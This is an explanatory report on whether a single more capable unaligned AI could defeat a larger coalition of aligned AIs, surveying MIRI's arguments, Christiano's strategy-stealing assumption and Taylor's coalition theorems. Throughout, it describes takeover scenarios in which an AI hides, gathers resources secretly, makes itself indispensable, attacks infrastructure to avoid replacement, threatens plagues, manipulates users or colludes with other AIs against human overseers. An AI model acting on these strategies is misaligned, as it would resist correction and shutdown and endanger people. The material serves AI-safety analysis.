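# Whether one smarter AI can defeat a larger coalition of weaker ones

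## What the question asks and what the answer depends on

Whether one AI system could defeat a larger group of less capable ones is an open question in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm. The single system is better at thinking and planning, but the group has more computing power, money, factories and people.

Suppose several companies and governments already run aligned AI systems, meaning they pursue what their developers or users want. These systems and the people they serve hold 99% of the world's computing power and wealth. Then a new, unaligned system appears that is more capable than any of the aligned ones and holds the remaining 1%. It may have stolen the hardware, earned the money to rent it, or come from a developer that already owned a large data centre. Which side ends up in control?

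### Why the answer matters

The answer determines whether early aligned systems can protect the world from later unaligned ones. This protection would still be needed after someone solved the technical problem of alignment, because nothing forces the next developer to use the solution. In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) argues that even if the first superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work) is aligned, other parties will build their own unless one organisation with an aligned system gains total dominance. Without that dominance, he expects armed forces, intelligence agencies and malicious groups to adapt the methods behind safe products to build less restrained systems.

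If aligned AIs with 99% of the resources can reliably defeat misaligned ones with 1%, the world can survive some misaligned systems. The aligned AIs' early lead would then provide ongoing protection, and the main task would be to keep them well supplied and alert. If the side with 1% wins, one mistake by one developer is enough to cause disaster, and safety depends on stopping every misaligned system before anyone runs it.

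In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2022) expects good AGIs to fail to stop out-of-control ones in many scenarios, partly because attack is easier than defence and partly because humans will not trust good AGIs enough to let them act. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the mental work humans do.) Byrnes considers drastic remedies, including forcibly preventing anyone from creating AGI and relying on friendly AGIs that humans can no longer correct. Few people would accept such measures if the coalition could be expected to win without them. The post *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that defensive AI might reduce the need for hard-won international agreements, such as a pause in development, but that the balance between attack and defence remains uncertain even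 if developers solve alignment.

### Intelligence, resources and the meaning of "one"

Intelligence here means the ability to achieve goals, whether or not the system is conscious or thinks like a human. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses the same idea to argue that highly intelligent agents should be very effective at achieving their goals, even when nobody can predict how.

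*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2022) points out that an AI with more computing power can run more copies of itself, run them faster, or train new systems. An AI that moves to a bigger data centre therefore achieves more without getting any better at choosing what to do. To separate skill from resources, this report defines the capability gap as how much better one side is, per unit of resources, at choosing actions that achieve its goals. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026) defines capability in nearly the same way, as the amount of its goal that an AI achieves with each unit of resources. In its model, an AI with capability κ and a share *r* of all resources produces κ × *r*, as long as humans receive enough to maintain the labour and infrastructure the AI depends on. If humans receive less, the AI produces only a fraction of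 κ × *r*, and that fraction is larger the less the AI needs them.

If we apply the same multiplication to the case above, the two sides would be equally productive when the lone system is 99 times as capable as its opponents. This figure is only a reference point, because it assumes that output rises in direct proportion to resources and it covers only production, while a conflict also involves destroying, hiding and taking things.

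Resources are everything else a side can use. Carlsmith's list includes computing power, money, automated factories and robots, human labour, and influence over people. The resource ratio is the larger side's total divided by the smaller side's, so it starts at 99 in this case. A single ratio is a simplification, because a side cannot freely convert one resource into another. For example, a chip factory costs billions of dollars and takes a long time to build, and having more money does not shorten the construction time much.

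A coalition is a set of separate agents that act together against a common opponent, with or without a formal agreement. Here it includes AI systems, companies, governments and ordinary people.

"One" AI here means one set of goals and abilities, however many copies share them, because anyone with the hardware can copy an AI. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* estimates how many copies a developer could run of the first AI able to do roughly any intellectual task a human can do. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so on Karnofsky's figures, the computing power used for training could run several hundred million copies for about a year each, a workforce equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The estimate is rough, because it assumes that the system arrives around 2036 and rests on a framework in which training costs are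 very high, but it rules out treating the lone AI as a single program on a single machine. Copying doesn't by itself make the lone AI the larger side, because the coalition can run copies too. If a copy takes the same computing power to run on either side, the coalition can run 99 for each one that the lone AI runs.

### What counts as defeat

Karnofsky uses "defeat" literally, to mean that all humans end up dead, enslaved or forcibly contained. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) defines a related term, "decisive strategic advantage", as a position strong enough for overwhelming military and economic dominance over the rest of the world. Both terms describe an outcome that the losers cannot reverse. In what follows, one side defeats the other when it seizes lasting control.

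Surviving is much easier than winning. An unaligned system that hides on a few rented servers for years has not won, although it may be waiting for a better chance. The coalition has not fully won either until it has shut down or securely confined every copy.

An AI's attack could kill a great many people even if it failed to defeat the coalition. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* describes one such attack, a "blitz", in which an AI that expects its developer to replace it attacks power grids, banks and communications at once. The AI may attack even if it knows its chances are poor, since waiting means certain shutdown. The distinction between doing damage and winning already applies to existing systems. In September 2026, Axios reported in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that AI agents had recently acted autonomously and maliciously. The article also cited the 2026 International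 AI Safety Report, which found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control.

A conflict can also end in a settlement, in which the weaker coalition avoids defeat but may still lose a great deal. Mohseni shows that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if talks broke down, and that a side fearing a destructive fight may accept terms that leave it poorer than it was before the stronger party existed.

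### Measuring a capability gap: the Elo rating

Games offer the best-developed measure of how much better one player is than another. The Elo rating, which the World Chess Federation adopted in 1970, gives each player a number, and the difference *d* between two players' numbers predicts the result:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

For a lead of 400 points, the power of ten is 10⁻¹ and the expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91, so the stronger player wins about ten points for every one the weaker player wins. The expected score is 0.5 for equal players, 0.76 for a 200-point lead and 0.99 for an 800-point lead. The 400 in the formula is a convention. According to course notes from the University at Buffalo, *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024), the US Chess Federation already used 200 points as the width of a class of players, and Arpad Elo scaled the formula so that a lead of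 one class would give a score of roughly 75%.

A draw counts as half a point, so the expected score differs from the chance of winning. A score of 0.91 over 100 games could mean 91 wins and 9 losses, or 82 wins and 18 draws. In the second case the weaker player never wins but avoids losing 18 times. That difference matters a lot to a coalition whose aim is to stay in control.

In *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, the statistician Arthur Berg derives the Elo formula from a simple model in which each player's performance varies at random around a typical level from game to game, and whoever performs better wins. A player rated 2,500 performs between about 2,230 and 3,050 in 95% of games. Berg tested the formula on about 2.1 million games between strong human players and found that it fits well, though the weaker player does slightly better than it predicts. In nearly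 100,000 games between chess programs, the weaker program did worse than predicted. Elo gaps may therefore understate a stronger machine's advantage over a weaker one, at least in chess.

Ratings are of limited use here because each applies to one game and one pool of players, and no rating exists for taking over the world. They also describe contests in which both players start with the same pieces, so the resource ratio is 1. Handicap games, where the stronger player gives up a knight or a queen before the start, are closer to the 99-to-1 case.

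### Two opposed views

According to one view, a large enough lead in intelligence makes up for any shortage of resources. A superintelligent system would find plans and weapons that its opponents could not foresee, and use them to acquire whatever it lacked at the start. Amadori and colleagues find this view both among people who think the system's developers would control it, and so dominate everyone else, and among people who think nobody would control it.

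The opposing view is that the side with the most resources wins, provided it has capable AI of its own, because it could copy whatever strategy worked for its opponent and could also build defences in advance. Paul Christiano (2019) made the copying premise explicit in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. Vitalik Buterin (2025) makes the argument about defences in *My response to AI 2027*, which responds to a scenario in which an AI kills almost everyone with engineered diseases. He argues that technologies already in development would make such a clean victory much harder.

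### Five things on which the answer turns

1. The capability gap. A lead in general ability may hide very different leads in hacking, persuasion, biology and logistics. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that if the attacker can win in just one domain that is sufficient for takeover, strong defences everywhere else do not help. The gap can also change during the conflict, since either side may use its AI to build better AI.

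2. The resource ratio. The starting figure of 99 overstates what the coalition can bring to a fight, because most of its computing power and labour is busy running the economy. If it can spare one part in twenty while its opponent commits everything, the working ratio is about five to one. Law matters here too. The same post notes that defensive systems have legal access to money, staff and the cooperation of the authorities, whereas an unaligned system can steal money and break into data centres.

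3. How the contest converts capability and resources into victory. Twice the resources might double a side's strength, more than double it, or barely change it. Nielsen worries about what he calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple technology that could kill most of humanity. If one exists, an attacker can do enormous harm with very little, and the coalition's wealth helps only so far as it can buy protection. The attacker would still need some way to survive and take control afterwards.

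4. Whether the coalition acts as one. Its 99% belongs to rival companies and governments, which have to notice the threat, agree about it and let their AI systems respond. Some owners may even want an AI to take over. The systems themselves could also change sides, and Karnofsky argues that a balance of power among many AIs gives little protection if they are willing to coordinate against humans. If a third of the coalition's resources went over to the other side, the ratio would fall from 99 to 1 to less than 2 to 1.

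5. How much of the outcome skill can control. No amount of intelligence wins more than half of all fair coin tosses. Some tasks have a skill ceiling, a level of play beyond which more ability no longer improves results; in noughts and crosses, a perfect player can only draw against a careful child. Other systems are chaotic, meaning that they magnify tiny differences in their starting state until nobody can predict their later course. Where luck decides much of the result, the richer side has an advantage of its own, because it can afford to lose several times and its opponent may not survive losing once.

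## The argument that superior intelligence overwhelms numbers

The best-known argument that the lone AI would win comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California non-profit that has studied AI alignment for two decades. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares make it in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and in a long online supplement. Their argument is mostly about a superintelligence against humanity. Some of their reasons are weaker against a coalition that has capable AI of its own, because it is a stronger opponent.

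### The steps of the argument

The argument starts from the number of things an agent can do. MIRI's *The Problem* holds that real life offers far more options than chess, so defenders could anticipate a hundred kinds of attack and still miss most of what a superintelligence might try. *AI can win a conflict against us*, a page from the educational site AISafety.info, adds that this only matters if the space of strategies is large and complex enough to contain surprisingly effective ones. Its examples include hacking, persuasion, engineered diseases and anonymous business of the kind that made Bitcoin's unknown inventor a fortune. Defenders already know about all of these and can prepare for them, so the last item on the list, things nobody has thought of, matters most to the argument. But a large space of strategies gives the defenders more options too, and its size alone does not show that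 it contains a winning plan for a side with 1% of the resources.

The second step is technology, which MIRI gives as the core reason to expect a decisive win. A modern army would crush an eleventh-century one, and a superintelligence could gain a similar lead by inventing new technology. MIRI pictures the superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed. A week would give them about 190 years of thinking, which MIRI rounds up to two hundred years of scientific progress.

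Thinking is only part of progress, as MIRI concedes. A car that is 100 times faster does not make grocery shopping 100 times faster, because of traffic and time spent in the shop. The effect is easy to calculate. If physical tests take up a share *f* of a project's time, and thinking becomes *s* times faster while the tests do not, the whole project speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{f + (1-f)/s}$$

If tests take up a tenth of a project's time, thinking 10,000 times faster makes the project only about 10 times faster. If they take up a hundredth, the project goes about 99 times faster. The number of tests the AI can avoid therefore matters much more than its exact speed. MIRI expects it to avoid most of them by planning carefully and running cheap simulations, as designers of space probes do because every real test is slow and expensive. MIRI also expects it to favour tiny machines or engineered microbes,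 because experiments on them run faster.

MIRI's imaginary nation has many minds, so it is a poor example of quality beating quantity. A bolder claim in the book has the same problem. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares think that even an AI at the level of a "moderately genius human" would beat humanity, because it could think faster, never rest and copy itself almost instantly, while a human takes about 20 years to reach adulthood. Karnofsky's argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* also relies on numbers rather than superior intellect. Copying and speed might be decisive against humans alone, but a coalition with its own AIs has both, so the lone AI's only remaining advantage is the quality of its thinking.

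The third and fourth steps concern timing and secrecy. MIRI writes that a superintelligence "will not offer a fair fight". The superintelligence would choose when and where to act, and would make itself undetectable or indispensable until it could strike decisively. It could also prepare many takeover attempts at once, only one of which would have to work. If 20 attempts each had a 5% chance and were independent, at least one would succeed 64% of the time. Independence is a generous assumption, because the attempts would share one small pool of resources and the first to fail would alert the coalition to the rest.

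The last step is that weaker minds cannot make up the difference by joining together. In Yudkowsky's short story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a small-town chess player named Mr. Humman loses to a visiting master and then offers to become his partner. Humman reasons that every player has different strengths, so a team of four players like himself should be able to crush anyone. Another character explains that Humman would be no help to the master, because a better player's moves are better in nearly all positions, which leaves the weaker player few strengths to add. The master would need longer to explain a question to Humman than to answer it himself, and would then have to check Humman's answer. Humman could not find the master's weaknesses either, though the character concedes that other masters might.

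That concession matters because the coalition's best AIs may be closer to "other masters" than to Humman. Numbers are also less useful in chess than elsewhere. A side makes one move at a time, so extra players can only give advice, but a coalition can guard thousands of computer systems at once without needing a single brilliant mind.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky and Soares describe intelligence as the special power that made humans the dominant species, and they expect a greater intelligence to take over that position. *AI can win a conflict against us* applies the same idea to conflict. It argues that if all the world's chimpanzees banded together, humans would defeat them despite being physically weaker, even if the two sides were equal in number.

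Equal numbers are very different from the smarter side being outnumbered 99 to 1. In reality, there are billions of humans and only a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, so human dominance today does not show what happens when the less intelligent side is larger.

It is also unclear how much of the human advantage comes from individual intelligence. In *How Culture Makes Us Smarter*, Stewart-Williams calls intelligence the traditional explanation, citing Yudkowsky, and contrasts it with culture. The high point of chimpanzee culture is fishing for termites with twigs, as it was ten thousand years ago. Since then, humans have gone from stone tools to spacecraft. Human brains have changed little in that time, so most of the growth in human power must have come from knowledge people accumulated and passed on.

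*Intelligence Is a Shared Resource*, a blog post on the same theme, goes further and argues that without knowledge acquired from others, humans do not do much better than other large-brained apes on tasks involving causes, quantities or space. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the best-known comparison tested two-year-old children, whose minds were still developing. Even so, fifty adults with no tools, language or inherited skills would be much more evenly matched with fifty chimpanzees than a modern army would be, and it is not obvious that the humans would win.

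Cooperation may also explain human dominance. In a passage from *Sapiens* that Farnam Street quotes, the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that humans rule the world because they can cooperate flexibly with countless strangers, while chimpanzees do so only with a few individuals they know well. Scientific American's *What Makes Humans Different Than Any Other Species* describes a theory, which it calls speculative, that working together in small bands set off the mental changes that led to language and culture.

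Both culture and large-scale cooperation depend on having many people. A bigger population has more people to make discoveries and remember them. On this reading, the chimpanzee comparison partly supports the view that the coalition would win, since humans won as a large and well-connected group.

The comparison still has some force, because no number of chimpanzees would build a spacecraft. Individuals need some minimum ability to learn from each other before greater numbers help much, and chimpanzees seem to fall short of it. The coalition's humans and AIs already have that ability, so the comparison holds only if the lone AI has another, equally important ability that they lack. *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* suggests a few, such as entirely new senses, a detailed view of its own workings, and a thousand copies that share every memory and skill. The coalition's AIs could probably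 share memories between copies too.

### The amateur and the grandmaster

Robert Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, compared humanity fighting an advanced AI to an amateur playing chess against a grandmaster. According to the blogger titotal's *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, Miles thought it pointless to go into the details of such a fight because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent". The amateur can be sure of losing without knowing how. *AI can win a conflict against us* explains that anyone who could reliably predict the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, would be as good as Carlsen.

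Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. They call predicting its exact moves a "hard call" but predicting that it will win an "easy call". They consider a superintelligence's victory over humanity an easy call too.

The grandmaster comparison is a good answer to people who refuse to worry until someone describes exactly how an AI would win. It is unreasonable to demand the winning plan in advance when the opponent is better at finding plans. The comparison is less useful for deciding who wins, because confidence in the grandmaster comes from long experience of games with equal pieces, but the lone AI would start with 1% of the material.

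The real world differs from chess in ways that help both sides. titotal thinks secret information, new technology, betrayal and many more possible strategies all favour the more intelligent party. But an AI that people discover early would still depend on humans for electricity and hardware, and titotal notes that a missile heading for its servers would be hard to defeat with intelligence. Readers discussing *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* on the forum LessWrong disagreed about which side gains more. One thought life so much more complicated than chess that even a small lead in intelligence would probably be decisive. Another replied that real actions have such uncertain results that a lead might only show over a very long time, and might not matter in a single struggle for world domination.

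### Children governing sociopaths

The book's supplement rejects one natural response to the argument, which is to use some AIs to watch others. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* describes a city of sociopaths that a few children nominally govern. The sociopaths begin in rival factions, which suits the children, and the children use a chest of treasure to pay for reports of any plot. This works only until the sociopaths can take the chest for themselves.

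The supplement discusses a scheme in which humans set untrustworthy AIs to work on the alignment problem and reward them for informing on each other. Success would give humans permanent control, so the AIs would have the strongest reason to join forces just before they finished the work. The supplement compares this to asking the sociopaths to complete a ritual that makes the children rulers forever.

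The story assumes a gap at least as wide as the one between a child and an adult, and that every adult in the city is a sociopath. If most of the adults were loyal to the children, the children's weakness would matter much less. Humans in a coalition with aligned AIs are in the same position as those children. The coalition could still lose if the lone AI were far more capable than the aligned ones, but the gap between humans and the lone AI would no longer decide the outcome.

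Other comparisons from the same circle assume even wider gaps. The supplement's *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* imagines a city whose laws put mice in charge, and predicts that humans would soon hold nearly all the power. On the Clearer Thinking podcast, MIRI's Malo Bourgon said that whoever had an AI as far above humans as humans are above ants would probably have a decisive advantage over everyone else, because it would let them develop technologies that people today can hardly imagine. Unlike mice and ants, people can understand a contract and inspect a computer, and a coalition's AIs could do both better. These examples show that a large enough gap is decisive, but not that the gap between two AI systems would be anywhere near that large.

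Yudkowsky has a separate reason for doubting that aligned AIs will exist to help. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a transcript from September 2021, he says that a handful of coordinated projects, or even major governments unwilling to risk nuclear war, could not stop someone else from building a lethal AI a few months or years later. Asked why an aligned AI couldn't stop the next group, he answers that aligning a system powerful enough to do that is too difficult in the time available. He is predicting that no strong coalition of aligned AIs will exist, not that such a coalition would lose.

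### Whether the argument proves too much

titotal's main objection is that the same reasoning would predict victory at any resource ratio. It goes from "the AI is much smarter" to "the AI will find a winning plan" without mentioning how much the AI has to work with. If that were valid, an AI on one old laptop would beat the whole world. It would also be obvious that Stockfish must beat an amateur after giving up its queen, and titotal, a casual player, won nine out of ten such games. *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?* makes a similar point about AlphaZero, a chess program that taught itself to play, estimating that a grandmaster should beat it reliably if it starts without its queen.

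According to the LessWrong discussion, a later chess program designed for queen handicaps easily beats players of titotal's strength, so these particular examples are not the best support for the objection. The objection still holds if some handicap is too large for better play to overcome, and one is, because a player with only a king cannot give checkmate.

Yudkowsky makes a "proves too much" argument against the other side. In his story, Humman claims that nothing can be smarter than a human because intelligence is too complicated to rank on a single scale. Humman's opponent replies that this would also prove that humans are no smarter than squirrels. That is a fair answer to anyone who denies that large capability gaps are possible, but titotal accepts that they are.

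A better reply to titotal is that a smart enough opponent would never accept a fight it would probably lose. One LessWrong commenter argues that the weaker but smarter side would make alliances, deceive, hide and gather resources in secret. Stories in which an AI goes to war while hopelessly outmatched are therefore implausible, because the AI chooses a worse strategy than a human would in its place. A reader of titotal's blog adds that no superintelligence would let humans learn of the fight until it had guaranteed victory.

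This reply saves the argument, but only by changing it so that intelligence wins by acquiring resources before the fight starts. MIRI warns that people underestimate how few doublings exponential growth needs. A side that begins with 1 unit against 99 catches up in fewer than seven doublings if the coalition stands still. But the coalition would be growing too, and the AI would find it harder to hide as it grew, because people are more likely to notice it using a tenth of the world's computing power than a few rented servers. The AI's best route may be the other one MIRI mentions, which is to make itself indispensable so that people willingly hand over resources and see nothing to resist.

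The reply also depends on the AI being able to wait. An AI facing replacement, as in the "blitz" scenario, cannot wait, and neither can one that investigators have already found. Such an AI has to fight at bad odds or give up, however clever it is.

### Which premises could be measured

Several of the disagreements are about facts. Companies can record how much of a research project's time is spent thinking and how much is spent waiting for experiments, then see whether the share spent waiting falls as better AI takes over the planning. This would test MIRI's belief that a superintelligence could treat every project like a space probe. Researchers can also have teams of weaker AI models compete against a stronger one and see whether larger teams do better, which is directly relevant to Humman's proposal.

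Secrecy is harder to test. A developer can train a model to conceal a goal, ask inspectors who don't know the goal to look for it, and count how often they succeed. A superintelligence would presumably hide a goal better than the test model, so the success rate would probably overstate inspectors' chances of finding it, but a low rate would still be a clear warning.

Testers can also partly measure the size of the lead at any time by comparing the best AI with the next best, although a sudden breakthrough could make last month's comparison useless. According to the supplement, a single AI could plausibly pull far enough ahead to dominate all its competitors, but this too is hard to judge.

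The argument assumes that a winning plan exists which nobody on the weaker side can imagine, and this assumption is hard to test. Defenders can search for such plans, and with good AI they can search much harder than humans could alone. But if they find nothing, they cannot know from the search whether no plan exists or they were not clever enough to see it.

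## The argument that the side with most resources wins

The case for the larger side starts from symmetry. If two groups are the same size and can do the same things, neither should expect to end up with less. A side of 99 such groups should then end up with 99 times as much as a single group. The AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proved a version of this for an idealised contest, and Paul Christiano turned it into an argument about AI.

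### Taylor's two theorems

In *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*, Taylor studies a contest in which *n* players compete for shares of a fixed prize. Each player *i* chooses an action, *aᵢ*, and the result may also depend on some fact about the world, *x*, that the players do not know. Player *i* then receives a share *sᵢ*. The game is "unit-sum" if

$$s_i \ge 0 \quad\text{and}\quad s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_n = 1$$

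so one player can only gain at another's expense. It is symmetric if the result depends on which actions the players take and not on who takes them. In other words, when players swap actions they also swap shares. Formally, for every reordering *p* of the players,

$$s_i(x, a_{p(1)}, \dots, a_{p(n)}) = s_{p(i)}(x, a_1, \dots, a_n)$$

A coalition is a set of players who choose their actions together. Its policy is a probability distribution over those actions, such as "both play rock half the time and paper otherwise".

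**Theorem 1.** For any ε > 0 and any number of players, there is a symmetric unit-sum game in which any coalition with more than half the players can get at least 1 − ε of the prize on average.

The proof describes a game in which everyone picks a number from 1 to *k*, where 1/*k* is no larger than ε, and the players who chose the most popular number split the prize equally. The members of the majority secretly agree on a random number and all pick it, which makes it the most popular. Each outsider has a 1 in *k* chance of guessing it. With 100 numbers, six allies playing against four outsiders can expect more than 99% of the prize.

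So no strategy guarantees a minority a worthwhile share in every game. But the theorem only shows that some games are this bad for minorities, and a real conflict may be nothing like them. The majority also has to keep the number it picks secret, because an outsider who learned it could pick it too and take an equal share. Taylor points out that a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse.

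**Theorem 2.** Suppose a coalition has at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players in a symmetric unit-sum game, where *k* is a whole number greater than 1. Then, whatever policies the other players use, the coalition has a policy that gets it at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the prize on average, for any value of *x*.

In this proof, the coalition copies its opponents' policy. The opponents make up at most 1/*k* of the players, so the coalition can form *k* − 1 teams of the same size as the opposing group. Each team samples its actions from that policy, independently of the other teams, and any players left over can do as they like. By symmetry, each of these *k* groups has the same expected share. The total prize is 1, so the opponents' expected share is at most 1/*k*. For a coalition with 99 players out of 100, *k* is 100 and the guaranteed expected share is 99%.

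The coalition doesn't need to know *x*, because if the opponents' policy happens to suit the true facts, copies of that policy suit those facts equally well. Spying also matters less, because each team only has to keep its own secrets and is no larger than the opposing group.

The coalition needs to know its opponents' policy, but not which actions they will draw from it. Taylor calls copying a major problem in practice, because the best way to gain resources depends on an agent's situation. For example, a plan to buy the cheapest land nearby leads to different purchases in Kansas and in Kenya. To copy an opponent, the coalition would have to work out how that opponent chooses a plan based on its circumstances, and Taylor does not know how to do this in general.

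### How a majority can lose

Readers of Taylor's post found that a majority can still do worse than one would expect from its size. In a simple example, five people each pick red or blue. Each person in the larger group pays a dollar to each person in the smaller group, and nobody pays if all five pick the same colour.

Two of the five players agree to always pick different colours. If the other three all pick blue, four people are on blue and one is on red. The ally on red collects $4 and the ally on blue pays $1, so the pair gains $3. If two of the others pick blue and one picks red, three people are on blue and two are on red. Each person on red collects $3 and each person on blue pays $2, so the pair gains $1. The amounts are the same if the colours are swapped. The other three players therefore lose a total of $1 or $3, even if they see the allies' choices before making their own.

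This is consistent with Theorem 2. Adding $2 to each player's result makes every result nonnegative, and dividing by the new total of $10 turns the results into shares of a prize. The three players' best combined result, a loss of $1, becomes (6 − 1)/10, or half the prize. They make up 60% of the players, which is enough for the theorem's guarantee with *k* = 2 but not with *k* = 3, and the guarantee for *k* = 2 is also half the prize. Theorem 1 does not apply because it concerns a different game, designed to reward agreement.

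The three lose because they do not divide evenly into pairs. Two of them can copy the allies and do as well, but the third has no partner and bears the whole loss. A commenter on *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games* noted that in larger games of this kind, a coalition with almost two-thirds of the players may be unable to get more than half the prize.

Leftover players matter much less when the sides are very unequal. If the opponent has 1.5% of the players, the coalition can form 65 teams of that size with some players left over, and the theorem guarantees it 65/66 of the prize, or 98.48%, which is just below its 98.5% share of the players. A single player has no similar strategy in the colour game. If the other four split evenly between red and blue, the fifth always ends up in the larger group and pays $2.

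### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano applies Theorem 2 to a world in which an unaligned AI controls 1% of resources and humans control the rest. If the humans split into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI, then each group should expect at least as much influence as the AI gets. Together, the groups would have 99% of the influence over the long-run future.

This relies on what he calls the strategy-stealing assumption. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an equivalent strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if the humans can decide later what to do with it, which matters because people do not yet know what they want in the long run.

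The assumption is most plausible for strategies for gathering resources. An aligned AI can run the same business as an unaligned one and pay the profits into a different account. Some strategies depend on numbers, such as preferring to work with people who share one's values, and a majority can copy these from a minority, but a minority can't copy them from a majority. Christiano admits that he has no clean argument for the assumption, which could fail if, for example, a parliament's obscure rules allowed a manoeuvre that helps one set of values but no other.

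A strategy-stealing argument in game theory requires only that one player could use the strategy available to the other. The word "stealing" is misleading because it suggests that the aligned AIs would watch their opponent and imitate it. In the discussion below his post, Christiano explains that the aligned AI would use whatever procedure the unaligned AI used to find its strategy. It could therefore discover a dangerous plan without waiting to see it carried out.

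That only partly answers the objection that nobody can copy a surprise attack after it has killed them. If striking first is the best available strategy, knowing this helps the coalition only if it also knows that it has an enemy and can either attack the AI's hardware or build defences in time. An AI that hides well can leave the coalition with nothing to attack.

### Where the symmetry breaks

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail and considers the alignment problem the most important. If developers can build highly capable AIs but cannot make them pursue human goals, then building a very smart AI is a strategy that serves only the AI's goals. In the contest considered here, the coalition already has aligned AIs, but alignment could make them weaker if developers have to limit them or check their work more often.

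A perfectly aligned AI could also be at a disadvantage because of its values. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, separates this disadvantage from the technical burden of alignment. An unaligned AI may be willing to lie and steal when an AI with good values is not. Carlsmith thinks the strategy-stealing assumption may well be false in important ways, and worries most about "locusts", agents that value growth and consumption for their own sake. A locust might burn a whole galaxy's resources to reach the next one 1% faster. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something would refuse to copy this strategy, and could not bargain with the locust to prevent it, because the locust wants exactly this outcome.

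The coalition is also weaker because its humans have bodies that can be attacked. An AI that doesn't need people can threaten to release an engineered plague or destroy the ecosystems they live on, and the coalition cannot make the same threat. Aligned AIs may also need humans to stay alive, because an AI built to do what a person wants has to be able to find out what that is. Christiano adds that the lone AI could instead be the more vulnerable side, because machines rely on complicated infrastructure of their own. An AI with one large data centre, for example, may be easier to destroy than eight billion people.

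The AI does not need to kill people if it can change their minds. If an aligned AI does whatever its user wants, an opponent can redirect it by manipulating the user. People could protect themselves by talking only in tightly controlled settings, but Christiano expects many to find isolation from other humans too great a sacrifice. Some ideas may also be easier to spread than others, so a side whose goals fit a simple, catchy ideology can win supporters in ways that a side with complicated goals cannot.

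Threats undermine Taylor's result more directly. In Christiano's example, agents with 1% of the resources threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The agents with the other 99% cannot copy this threat, because they would lose far more by carrying it out. If they gave in, the first group's share would rise from 1% to 50% without a fight. Christiano has no firm view on how serious this problem is.

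The mathematical reason is that Taylor's argument assumes a prize of fixed size. In a comment on Christiano's post, the researcher Lukas Finnveden observes that the argument needs this assumption and that it does not hold in the real world. A threat works by putting the whole prize at risk. Finnveden also points to a less obvious version of the problem, in which small groups do less to prevent extinction because they have less to lose, yet benefit as much as everyone else when larger groups work to prevent it.

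Recklessness is similar to making threats, except that the danger is a side effect. An AI that does not mind a 5% chance of destroying the world can use fast, risky technologies that a cautious coalition rejects. Christiano doubts that this matters much, because causing human extinction deliberately seems far easier than causing it by accident. He notes that this could change with new technology. His reasoning is also not very reassuring if the AI is willing to cause extinction deliberately.

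Coordination may be easier for AIs than for humans. Several unaligned AIs whose goals can be written down precisely could agree on an exact compromise and act as one, while the humans fail to form 99 groups that work equally well. A single AI with many copies avoids the problem altogether. Christiano is fairly optimistic about human coordination, because people who all want flexible influence have ways to pool it. They could divide the proceeds of a joint project, or hold a lottery in which one winner controls everyone's contribution and each participant's expected influence stays the same. Governments seem unlikely to enter such a lottery.

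### Saving and spending

The last failure Christiano describes arises because humans want many things besides influence over the distant future, including food, holidays and hospitals. Suppose an AI has 1 unit of resources and humans have 99. If the AI devotes everything to gaining influence and humans devote a tenth of their resources to it, the AI is competing against 9.9 units and can expect about 9% of the influence instead of 1%.

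Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage, which the majority might take back by taxing savers. Suppose the humans start with 99 units of wealth and the AI with 1. The advantage is one-time if the humans set aside a tenth of their wealth and reinvest everything it earns, because those 9.9 units then grow as fast as the AI's 1. But the advantage grows every year if they keep all 99 units invested and spend nine-tenths of the earnings. If both sides earn 10% a year and the AI reinvests everything, its wealth grows by 10% a year and the humans' by 1%, so the AI catches up in about 54 years.

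Mohseni finds the same pattern in a model with several AIs that care about humans to different degrees. AIs that give resources to people have less to reinvest, so they grow more slowly than AIs that give nothing. If every AI cares equally, the human share can stay constant. But if even one AI cares too little to give, the human share eventually falls below a certain minimum, however small that AI is at first. This process is slow compared with an attack, and the coalition would have decades to notice it and tax or shut down the AI responsible.

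### Stopping a minority instead of copying it

A coalition can also use its size more directly. Christiano remarks that a large group of humans does not have to copy a harmful strategy, because it can prevent the minority from carrying it out. For example, the coalition can cut off a data centre's electricity, freeze bank accounts or refuse to sell chips to an unknown buyer. This matters because several of the failures above concern strategies that decent people would not copy, such as engineering a plague.

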